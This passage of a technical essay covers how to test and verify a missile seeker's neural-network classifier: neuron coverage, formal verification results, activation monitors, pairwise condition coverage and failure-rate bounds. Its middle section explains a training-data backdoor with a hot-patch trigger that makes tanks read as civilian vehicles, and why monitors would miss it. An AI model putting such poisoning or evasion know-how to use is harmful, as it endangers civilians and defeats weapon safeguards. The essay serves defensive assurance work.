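Engineers have good reasons to make some of these assumptions about ordinary software. Ashmore and Banks list four features that make coverage useful for code and argue that networks have none of them. The table applies their list to the missile.

| Feature | Abort code | Seeker's classifier |
|---|---|---|
| A complete set of requirements | "Abort if the track is lost or the score is too low" | Nobody can write down what every truck looks like in infrared |
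| Requirements that engineers can break down into small parts | Each condition in the code comes from a written requirement | No requirement specifies a particular neuron or weight |
| A close link between structure and behaviour | A branch that never ran has a known purpose | The effect of a neuron on behaviour is indirect and poorly understood |
| An efficient way to measure coverage | A standard tool records which code ran | The missile's processor may not output activations |

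The four problems are not equally serious. A simulator of the missile's chip could solve the last one. The first is partly a matter of degree, because a programme can still set requirements for the whole classifier, such as a minimum success rate on trucks at two kilometres. The second and third are much harder to overcome, because they remove what the avionics standard relies on when coverage is incomplete. Nobody can trace a neuron that never activated to a requirement, as an engineer can with a branch of code that never ran.

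In ordinary safety-related software, low-level requirements specify how to implement the design. A network has no such requirements, so Banks and Ashmore (2019), in *Requirements Assurance in Machine Learning*, treat its training data as an abstract form of them. They name nine areas in which developers need confidence in the data, for instance that it is sufficient, unbiased, consistent with itself and relevant to the high-level requirements.

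If the training data contains the requirements, a gap in the data is a missing requirement. Structural coverage cannot reveal that gap, because it measures how far the tests exercise the trained network. In *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, a presentation from the aerospace company Collins Aerospace, Cofer (2023) writes that structural coverage metrics "don't work" for networks because 100% is too easy to reach and the metrics cannot detect unintended behaviour, missing requirements or insufficient data.

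### Missing data and hidden behaviour

Banks and Ashmore illustrate the problem of missing data with an imaginary drone that uses a network to detect when it has landed. A very smooth landing on wet ground might look like flight, because the accelerometers would register almost nothing and reflections could make the laser altimeter read too high. If the developers never recorded such a landing, the network has probably not learned to recognise one. A test set from the same flights would also lack such a landing, even if it activated every neuron.

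An inactive neuron can point to an untested feature, as Pei and colleagues hoped it would, only if the network has a neuron for that feature. In their example the feature was a red nose. If none of the seeker's training images showed a bus under a camouflage net, the network may have no neuron that responds to netting, and the list of inactive neurons would not show that netting was untested.

An attacker may also have hidden a behaviour on purpose. In a backdoor attack, the attacker tampers with training so that the network works normally until a particular trigger appears in the input. An enemy with access to the seeker's training data could add images of tanks with a small hot patch on the turret, all labelled "civilian vehicle". The missile might then fail to target tanks with that patch.

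Such a backdoor can exist even when ordinary images activate every neuron. Suppose the seeker gives most tanks a tank score of 5, and its civilian-vehicle score is the sum of two neurons, J and K. On ordinary images of tanks, each neuron ranges from 0 to 3, but their sum never exceeds 4, so "tank" wins. The hot patch drives both neurons to 3 at once, and "civilian vehicle" wins by 6 to 5. Ordinary images can cover both neurons, every section of their ranges, and all four on/off combinations, for instance with values of 2 and 2 when both are on. The trigger does not push either neuron outside its training range.

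A careless attacker might leave a neuron that responds only to the backdoor's trigger, and that neuron would appear on the list of uncovered ones. The list is therefore worth checking, but finding no such neuron does not rule out a backdoor. Ashmore and Banks treat backdoor detection as a separate task that needs its own techniques.

### Replies in defence of coverage

Aviation authorities require code coverage even though it does not prove that a program is correct, so imperfection alone is not a good reason to reject neuron coverage. But DO-178C uses code coverage to check requirements-based tests, not to prove completeness, and a network lacks the written requirements needed for that check.

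Code coverage can also guarantee that tests find certain faults. In the missile's abort decision, every test set with full MC/DC exposes an "and" typed in place of "or", because the set must include a test in which only one condition is true. This is the guarantee that Goodenough and Gerhart require, though only for one kind of fault. Researchers could make a similar claim for a network measure only if they named a kind of fault and proved that full coverage always exposes it. This is hard because a mistake in a network is usually spread over many weights.

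Future structural criteria may well find more faults than today's measures, but the argument from the two-neuron network applies to any purely structural criterion, because such a criterion ignores whether the network's output is correct. A criterion that also used the requirements or the operating conditions could do better. Cofer suggests measuring coverage in "scenario space" instead of "pixel space", by describing scenes in a scripting language and generating images from the descriptions. For some simple systems, Cofer thinks testers could cover the whole range of operating conditions at high resolution.

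Formal verification uses a program called a verifier to search for mathematical proofs about a network. A test checks one input, but a verifier can prove that a property holds for every input in a region. If coverage is meant to leave nothing unexamined, such a proof achieves this for that property and region.

### How a proof covers every input

The two-neuron network is small enough to verify by hand with interval bound propagation, one of the simplest methods. The verifier starts with a range of inputs and calculates the range of values each neuron could take. For x between 0 and 0.45, G lies between 0 and 0.45, and H between 0.55 and 1. G − H is therefore at most 0.45 − 0.55 = −0.10, so the weapon holds for every reading in the range.

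The rule also requires the weapon to hold for every reading up to 0.6. In that range G can be as high as 0.6 and H as low as 0.4, so G − H could reach 0.2 and the verifier cannot prove the property. A check at x = 0.6 gives G = 0.6 and H = 0.4, so the weapon engages when it should hold. The five tests missed this fault despite their full coverage, and a short calculation found it.

Bounds can also be too loose to prove a property that holds. G + H always equals 1 in this network, but if the verifier treats the two ranges as independent, it finds only that the sum lies between 0 and 2 for x between 0 and 1, which doesn't prove that the sum stays below 1.3. The verifier can split the range of x into quarters and calculate the bounds again. In each quarter the sum lies between 0.75 and 1.25, so it stays below 1.3 over the whole range. Repeatedly splitting the range and recalculating the bounds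 is called branch and bound.

Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, distinguish two kinds of verifier. An incomplete verifier calculates bounds once and returns "unknown" if they are too loose, but it never reports a false property as true. A complete verifier keeps splitting the problem into cases until it finds a proof or a counterexample, or runs out of time. It can split the inputs, or treat a neuron's "on" and "off" states as separate cases. In the worst case, each extra neuron doubles the number of cases, so the seeker's 1,000 neurons could produce 2¹⁰⁰⁰. In practice, most neurons may never switch within a small region of inputs, and the verifier can dismiss huge numbers of on/off patterns together without running any of them.

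Failing to find a counterexample does not prove that none exists among all possible inputs, and *Certified Learning under Distribution Shift* (2026) warns against this inference.

### What has to be written down first

A verifier needs a precise region of inputs and a precise property of the outputs. In *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety*, Corsi, Kim and Fox (2026) describe the usual question as whether any input in the region produces an output that breaks the property. If none does, the network behaves correctly throughout the region. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) likewise starts from a mathematical definition of correctness.

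The most important property for the seeker is that it never labels a bus "tank". Nobody can verify this directly, because no formula separates images of buses from all other images. If one did, the missile could use it instead of the classifier.

Researchers usually verify local robustness instead. They take one correctly labelled image and ask whether any small change to its pixels could change the network's answer. For a seeker image with 256 grey levels, allowing each pixel to change by up to two levels gives up to 5⁴⁰⁹⁶, or about 10²⁸⁶³, images. A successful proof covers all of them, which no amount of testing could do. But they all look like the same photograph of a bus. If the bus turns by a few degrees, its image will almost certainly fall outside this set, and the proof will no longer apply.

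A test set of 5,000 images could therefore give at most 5,000 small regions where the answer is certain, with no guarantee about the images between them. The programme would still have to choose which buses, angles and weather conditions to start from.

Another approach is to verify the classifier together with a generator, a second network that turns a few numbers into an image. If the numbers stand for distance and lighting, for example, the verifier could cover whole ranges of both. But the proof applies only to images the generator can produce, so if the generator never produces buses with hot engines, the proof doesn't cover them.

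### How far proofs reach in 2026

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), reports how thirteen tools performed on the same problems. Most problems had time limits of seconds or minutes. The table gives results for the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, on some of the tasks.

| Networks | Inputs that each proof had to cover | Proved | Counterexample found | Unsolved |
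|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance, 300 neurons | Ranges of five flight measurements | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Image classifiers with seven layers of 250 neurons | A given set of images | 25 | 127 | 28 |
| VGG-16, 138 million parameters | Changes to one or more pixels of a photograph | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | Changes of up to 1/255 in each pixel value | 123 | 0 | 77 |
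| Indoor object recognition | Tiny camera movements, such as 0.01 millimetres | 93 | 6 | 1 |
| Generated images of a vehicle ahead | Small ranges of distance and surroundings | 8 | 12 | 1 |
| Traffic-sign recognition with two-valued weights | Changes of up to 1 to 15 in pixel values | 0 | 36 | 9 |

The collision-avoidance networks are the most impressive case. They have only five inputs, each with a physical meaning, so engineers can state a property for a whole range of flight conditions. Some of these verification problems originally took days, but three tools have now solved all 186, each problem within about two minutes. Cofer describes a similar analysis of a Boeing collision-avoidance network. It confirmed that the aircraft always turns away from a dangerously close intruder flying in the same direction, but also showed that it fails to turn away from an oncoming intruder at the minimum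 distance.

For image classifiers, the proofs cover much smaller regions. The VGG-16 results show that large networks can sometimes be verified, and *Veriphi* (2026) reports similar evidence from a logistics network with 105.8 million parameters. The tool proved four of ten sampled problems robust to changes of 5%, taking an average of 2.6 seconds per problem. Difficulty depends on the network's design and the size of the region as well as the number of parameters. The competition's transformers had at most 76,000 parameters, but α,β-CROWN left 77 of their 200 problems unsolved.

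The classifiers with seven layers of 250 neurons are the closest in design to the seeker's. The tool found a counterexample for most of their problems, so the property was false. Size alone should not prevent a team from verifying the seeker, though the properties might turn out to be false. Vorobyov and Ilyushin point out that a single layer of 262,144 neurons with 4,096 inputs needs about 4 gigabytes of graphics memory for its weights, but the seeker's first layer has 600 neurons and would need only about 10 megabytes.

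Developers can train a network to be easier to verify, but they may have to accept lower accuracy. Ladner and colleagues describe several such networks for the CIFAR-10 photographs, with up to 1,000 seconds to verify each image.

| Network and permitted pixel change | Correct | Correct and proved robust | Ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard width, 2/255 | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| Wider, 2/255 | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
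| Standard width, 8/255 | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| Wider, 8/255 | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |

With changes of up to 2/255, the wider network is more accurate but is proved robust on fewer images. The verifier ran out of time on more than twice as many images for the wider network as for the other, so the lower count doesn't show that it is less robust. If all the images that timed out were robust, the figure would be 74.6% for the wider network and 72.6% for the other. A programme that quotes a proved percentage should therefore also report how many cases ran out of time.

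Verifiers can have bugs too. The competition recorded incorrect results or missing counterexamples for eight of the thirteen tools, including one case for the winner. One tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems, far more than any other tool. False proofs are hard to detect on those problems because their designers had removed most images with known counterexamples. ACT gave ten incorrect answers on other problems. Ladner and colleagues want future tools to produce proofs that a separate program can check. A weapon programme should ask for such a proof or at least confirm the result with a second, independent tool.

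Many verifiers also assume exact arithmetic, while computers round numbers. The competition's organisers found that whether a counterexample very close to a decision boundary is valid can depend on how the software rounds. A proof about the laboratory version of the seeker would therefore not automatically apply to an 8-bit version in the missile.

Better tools may arrive quickly. Two researchers at Stony Brook University built the second-placed verifier, Vibecheck, in two months by having the AI model Claude write the code. *NNV3* (2026) reports proving three properties of a small object detector in about two minutes each. For networks too large to analyze exactly, the tool offers a probabilistic mode, but its guarantee is statistical and does not cover every input.

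Corsi and colleagues avoid the problem of size by verifying only part of a robot's control system. A large model interprets camera images and instructions and passes a short list of numbers to a safety module with two layers of 32 neurons. The module also receives simple measurements, such as distances to obstacles, and chooses the robot's action. The verifier looks for regions where the module acts safely whatever numbers the large model sends, but it samples those regions, so even this guarantee is probabilistic. Outside those regions, a separate check can replace an unsafe action.

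The missile could have a similar module that receives the missile's position and determines whether to abort. With a suitable verifier, engineers might prove that the missile always aborts outside a permitted area, whatever the classifier outputs. Inside that area, the missile would still depend on the classifier to tell a tank from a bus, and the proof would not cover that classification.

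## What a coverage figure can be used for, and how to word the claim

A team may be able to prove that the missile aborts outside a permitted area, but it needs tests to measure how well the classifier tells a tank from a bus. Coverage figures can help the team build those tests, and recorded activations can help it monitor the classifier in service. To support the main claim, that the classifier seldom makes a dangerous mistake, the team needs test results from images that represent the conditions of use.

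### Uses that survive the criticism

Ashmore and Banks concluded that coverage of a network cannot give the confidence that code coverage gives, but they list five other things it could do:

- show whether it is worth collecting more training data
- compare the training data with independent test data by the activations they produce
- help to generate inputs that extend the training data
- help to choose the better-covered of two networks that perform about equally well
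- provide a benchmark of activation patterns for monitoring the network in service

They give no experimental results for these uses, and the evidence from other researchers supports some much better than others.

There is little reason to choose a network by its coverage. Dong and colleagues found that networks with higher neuron coverage tended to be slightly less robust. Byun and colleagues note that a single input would cover almost 100% of the neurons in a network of mostly sigmoid neurons, but a much smaller share in an equally good network of mostly tanh neurons, whose outputs run from −1 to 1.

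Comparing two sets of images on the same network avoids that problem. Suppose the training images activate 985 of the seeker's 1,000 hidden neurons and the test images activate 960 of those. A tester can list the 25 neurons that only training images activated and look at the training images that activate each one most strongly. If most of these images show vehicles in snow, the test set probably lacks snow. If the images have nothing obvious in common, the list does not help. The tester can also use high surprise values to find test images that are unlike anything in the training data.

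This comparison can reveal a test set made of near-copies, but the results of Aghababaeyan and colleagues give little reason to expect it to reveal smaller differences.

Coverage could also help a team decide which images to label. A few flights may record 100,000 frames when the budget covers labels for only 5,000. Choosing frames that add coverage could help the team avoid labelling the same truck hundreds of times. Byun and colleagues suggest this use, but in their experiments on nine networks, how well coverage worked depended heavily on the data, the network and the settings.

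The evidence is better for choosing images by their operating conditions. *Combinatorial Testing Applications for Artificial Intelligence Metacognition* (Lanus and Freeman, 2025) describes an experiment in which researchers retrained a model for a new region. Adding a few images that filled gaps in the conditions gave higher accuracy than adding the same number at random. *Active Learning with Combinatorial Coverage* (2023) uses the same kind of measure to choose which unlabelled data to label. The team should keep images chosen by any coverage measure out of estimates of the failure rate, because they over-represent unusual cases.

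Coverage has a mixed record as a guide for generating new training images. Retraining on images from DeepXplore improved accuracy a little. *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components* (Sahu and Carlan, 2024) describes a stop-sign recogniser that missed 3.3% of the signs in the original test set, but 98.3% when the images were altered to produce activation patterns that the test set lacked. Sahu and Carlan count this as a success in finding weaknesses. But an error rate that high could also mean that many of the altered images no longer looked like stop signs, in which case adding them to the training data would do harm.

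### Monitoring activations in service

Monitoring needs no coverage percentage. Cheng, Huang and Nührenberg (2018), in *nn-dependability-kit*, present a set of tools for driving systems that includes such a monitor. For the seeker, it could work as follows:

1. Run the training images through the finished network and store the on/off patterns of one layer, such as the last hidden layer.
2. In service, record the pattern that each new image produces in that layer.
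3. Compare it with the stored patterns. The distance between two patterns is the number of neurons that are on in one and off in the other.
4. Raise a warning if no stored pattern is close enough.

A warning means the classifier's answer has little support in the training data. The missile could then abort or, if it has a data link, refer the decision to the operator.

Sahu and Carlan tried this monitor on the stop-sign recogniser. Artificial snow raised the share of missed signs from 3.3% to 32.6%, but the share was 7.9% among the images the monitor let through. A monitor can lower this figure just by rejecting more images, so a test report should also give the share it rejected. The monitor barely helped against adversarial examples. The recogniser mistook 25.8% of them for stop signs without the monitor, and about 22% of those that passed it.

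The seeker's monitor could therefore help when the weather changes but give little protection against deliberate deception. It would miss the backdoor built from neurons J and K, because ordinary images already produce all four of the pair's on/off patterns. It also needs access to the activations on the missile's processor.

The Department of Defense already asks for monitoring in Manual 5000.101. Test organisations must enable timely detection of data drift (a change in the data the system receives) and support safeguards such as automatic alerts and a return to an earlier version of the model. An activation monitor could contribute to both.

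### Covering the operating conditions

In *Situation coverage*, Alexander, Hawkins and Rae (2015) explain why testers of autonomous robots need to look outside the system. They imagine a robot whose software distinguishes dry, wet and icy weather. Tests in all three would cover the software but would not reveal that it has no sensible response to snow.

Input-space coverage measures how many of the relevant operating conditions, or combinations of them, a test set contains. For combinations of t conditions,

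coverage = (combinations of t values in the test set) / (possible combinations of t values)

With t = 2 this is pairwise coverage. Suppose the seeker's testers choose four factors:

- vehicle: tank, truck or civilian vehicle
- time: day or night
- concealment: none, smoke or netting
- range: near or far

There are 3 × 2 × 3 × 2 = 36 complete combinations. The testers sort their camera images by these factors and find that all the images fall into six groups.

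| Group | Vehicle | Time | Concealment | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | tank | day | none | near |
| 2 | tank | night | netting | far |
| 3 | truck | day | smoke | far |
| 4 | truck | night | none | near |
| 5 | civilian vehicle | day | none | far |
| 6 | civilian vehicle | day | smoke | near |

They then count the pairs of values for every two factors.

| Factors | Possible pairs | Pairs present | Missing pairs |
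|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle and time | 6 | 5 | civilian vehicle at night |
| Vehicle and concealment | 9 | 6 | tank in smoke, truck under netting, civilian vehicle under netting |
| Vehicle and range | 6 | 6 | none |
| Time and concealment | 6 | 4 | netting by day, smoke at night |
| Time and range | 4 | 4 | none |
| Concealment and range | 6 | 5 | netting at near range |
| Total | 37 | 30 | 7 |

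Pairwise coverage is 30/37, or 81%. The last column is more useful than the percentage because the team can use it to decide what to photograph. Three more groups would supply all seven missing pairs: a nearby civilian vehicle under netting at night, a distant tank in smoke at night, and a distant truck under netting by day.

Cheng and colleagues automated this kind of search. They described six photographs of a German motorway by five factors and found that the photographs covered 32 of the 57 possible pairs of values. Their program then suggested conditions for a seventh photograph that would add seven more pairs. An engineer can set the program to ignore impossible combinations, such as sunshine at night.

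### What pairwise coverage misses

Even with all 37 pairs, the seeker's images would contain only nine of the 36 complete combinations. None of them would show a truck under netting at night, so the tests could not reveal a fault that occurs only in that case. Requiring every combination of three values would cover it but take more flights.

Unlisted factors are a more serious problem. Sahu and Carlan measured pairwise coverage for a network that marks railway tracks in images. The test set contained 712 of 714 pairs of labels, or 99.7%, but its weather labels included only sunny, rainy and cloudy. When the researchers added artificial fog to the test images, the network's score, which measures the overlap between the areas it marked and the correct ones, fell from 57.7% to 43.9%. The coverage figure did not reflect this weakness because fog was not among the labels.

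The measure also ignores how many images a pair has, so one photograph is enough to cover "truck at night". Sahu and Carlan recommend also checking the number of images in each group. Even a large group helps only if the classifier behaves much the same throughout it. Alexander and colleagues call this assumption the uniformity hypothesis and say a criterion is unconvincing without a reason to believe the hypothesis. If the seeker fails at 1,230 metres but works at 1,000 and 1,500, the label "near" or "far" is too coarse. The Acquisition Innovation Research Center's 2024 report on research for the Pentagon, *Digital Transformation in Test and Evaluation for AI/ML, Autonomous, and Evolving Systems*, leaves open how best to divide continuous factors such as distance.

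Experiments can help a team choose the factors. Lanus and Freeman describe training a model from scratch with one combination of conditions left out, then testing it on images with and without that combination. For aircraft in satellite images, the type of landscape, the hour of day and the image resolution affected both precision (the share of detections that were correct) and recall (the share of aircraft found). Season affected only recall, and the camera's viewing angle affected neither. The seeker's developers could use the same method to check whether to include engine heat as a factor, but they would have to train the classifier many times.

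### Comparing the conditions in two data sets

The same calculation can compare training data with images from a new area. The tester finds the pairs of conditions in the new images and calculates the percentage that are missing from the training data.

A model trained on images of aircraft from southern California did worse on images from northern California, but a model trained on the northern images did no worse on the southern ones. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (Lanus, Lee and Freeman, 2024) reports that the northern images contained 98% of the pairs found in the southern images, while the southern images contained only 88% of the pairs found in the northern ones.

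A single pair of regions is weak evidence, but other results are consistent with it. Lanus and Freeman report that, on a modified set of handwritten digits, accuracy was higher for test images whose combinations all occurred in training. The Acquisition Innovation Research Center found that performance varied more on combinations absent from training.

These comparisons fit both example criteria in Manual 5000.101, and they reveal gaps that people can understand. Lanus and colleagues suggest using them when a commander has a model trained in the desert but a mission in the Arctic. Depending on the gaps, the commander could use the model, choose another, collect more data, or require closer human supervision in conditions the model has not encountered.

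### Estimating the failure rate

Input-space coverage, like neuron coverage, does not depend on whether the classifier's answers are right, so testers have to count failures to support a claim about performance.

Suppose the classifier fails in a share p of the cases it will meet in service. The chance that it passes n independent tests drawn from those cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. If it passes them all, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

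(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 3,000 tests without a failure, the bound is 3/3,000, or 1 in 1,000. If the true failure rate were 1 in 1,000 or higher, the classifier would have at most a 5% chance of passing every test. To lower the bound to 1 in 10,000, the testers need about 30,000 tests without a failure (29,956 by the exact formula).

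The testers must define what counts as a failure before testing begins. No classifier will label every image correctly, but the programme could count as a failure only the dangerous mistake of labelling a civilian vehicle "tank". Then only tests on civilian vehicles count towards n. If a quarter of 12,000 images show civilian vehicles, n is at most 3,000.

The method still gives a bound when the component fails a test. With one failure in 3,000 tests, the bound rises to about 1 in 630. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (2022) gives an example in which a component tested on 100,000 images of stop signs may miss up to 148 and still meet its target. If the developers retrain the classifier to correct a failure, however, they have a new version, and the count starts again with new images.

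A classifier that never answers "tank" would also pass, because it would never mistake a bus for a tank, so the testers need a second requirement, such as a minimum share of tanks found. *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024) raises the possibility that developers have adjusted a system specifically to pass a zero-failure test. Keeping the independent test set away from the developers makes this harder.

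### When the 3/n bound fails

The bound depends on three assumptions, and a weapon can easily break all of them.

To estimate the failure rate in service, testers must draw test cases with the probabilities they have in operation, as *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) explains. If 40% of the civilian vehicles that the seeker will encounter appear at night, about 40% of those in the tests should too. A test set that gives every pair of conditions equal weight is good for finding gaps, but its failure rate is not the rate in service. A programme should build one set for coverage and draw another for the estimate, or reweight the coverage results to match operation.

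The tests must also be independent. Suppose the 3,000 images of civilian vehicles come from 60 passes over different vehicles, each with 50 nearly identical frames. A cautious tester would count 60 tests, not 3,000, and call a pass a failure if any of its frames produced the dangerous mistake. The bound is then about 5% of passes. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, found that assuming independence can make reliability estimates extremely optimistic. If the tests resemble one another, software with an unacceptable failure rate may still be very likely to pass a long series of them. The paper also shows how to include doubts about independence in the calculation, which gives a weaker but safer claim.

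Finally, conditions must stay the same after testing. If the army sends the missile from a desert to a snowy forest, the old tests no longer represent its use. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) calculates how much evidence an autonomous vehicle might keep after such a move. In its example, 1,000 scenarios without a failure in the old setting could replace only about 120 in the new one. The number depends on the assumptions, which included 80% confidence in the vehicle before any tests. The assumptions were also fairly favourable, because the share of adverse scenarios fell from 14% in the old setting to 9% in the new one, while a new theatre of war might well be harder than the last.

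An enemy can change the conditions on purpose. If a hot patch on the turret always makes the seeker miss a tank, then 30,000 successful tests without the patch don't show how often crews will use it. The failure rate could go from 1 in 10,000 to nearly every shot within days. No number of randomly drawn tests solves this, so the programme also needs people who try to deceive the classifier. Manual 5000.101 requires live-fire testing to include techniques such as poisoned training data and evasion, and the results belong in the test report under their own heading.

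Whatever the coverage figure, testing alone cannot show that a failure rate is very low. Alexander and colleagues write that it cannot justify a claim of fewer than one dangerous software failure in 10,000 hours. A claim that strong also needs other support, such as proofs about the abort module or limits on where commanders may use the missile.

### Judging "98% neuron coverage on 12,000 images, testing complete"

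Suppose a test report on the seeker contains this sentence. A reviewer can ask six questions, starting with the quickest to check. The answers below are invented.

1. Which measure and settings did the team use? It was plain neuron coverage with a threshold of 0 and no scaling, counted over the three hidden layers. The images activated 980 of 1,000 neurons at least once. This is one of the easiest measures to satisfy.
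2. Which version of the model did the team test? The figure belongs to version 3.1, but the missile carries version 3.2, which the developers retrained and converted to 8-bit numbers. The team repeats the measurement on a laboratory copy of version 3.2 and again gets 98%. It also runs the images on the missile's processor to check the answers.
3. How did the team obtain the images? A camera recorded 9,000 of them, and a program generated the other 3,000 from 50 seeds in order to raise coverage. The camera images alone cover 96%. The reviewer therefore sets the generated images aside and looks for other signs of an inflated figure.
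4. What coverage does a random set of the same size reach? The team draws 12,000 training images at random, and they also cover 96%. The first 100 of them already cover 95%. The figure therefore gives no sign that the test set is better than an arbitrary collection of images.
5. What counts as a fault, and how many did the team find? The original report does not say. On the missile's processor, the classifier labels 8,730 of the 9,000 camera images correctly. The reviewer asks separately about civilian vehicles labelled "tank". There are none in 2,400 images, but those images come from only 120 passes, so the bound is 3/120, or 2.5% of passes.
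6. Which conditions are absent? The camera images belong to the six groups in the worked example, so they contain 30 of 37 pairs. They show no civilian vehicles at night or under netting. The team did not record engine heat, and nobody tried to deceive the classifier.

If the team cannot answer the first two questions, the reviewer has no reason to consider the percentage further. The last two matter most for the decision to field the missile, and the original sentence addresses neither of them. A claim that the evidence supports would read:

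> Version 3.2 of the classifier, running on the missile's processor, correctly labelled 8,730 of 9,000 camera images (97%). It never labelled a civilian vehicle "tank" in 120 separate daytime passes. If these passes are independent and represent daytime use, we are 95% confident that this error occurs in fewer than 2.5% of such passes. The images contain 30 of the 37 pairs of values for vehicle, time, concealment and range. They include no civilian vehicles at night or under netting, and the annex lists the other five missing pairs. We did not test engine heat as a separate factor or try to deceive the classifier. The camera images activated 960 of the 1,000 hidden neurons in a laboratory copy at least once (threshold 0, no scaling), about as many as randomly chosen training images do. We do not offer the neuron figure as evidence that testing is complete.

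The new wording is much longer, but an official can act on it by restricting the missile to daytime use, ordering test flights over civilian vehicles at night, or deciding that a 2.5% bound is too high even by day. Lowering the bound to 1 in 1,000 would take about 3,000 independent passes without this error. Generating more images to activate the last 40 neurons would not reduce the number of passes needed.
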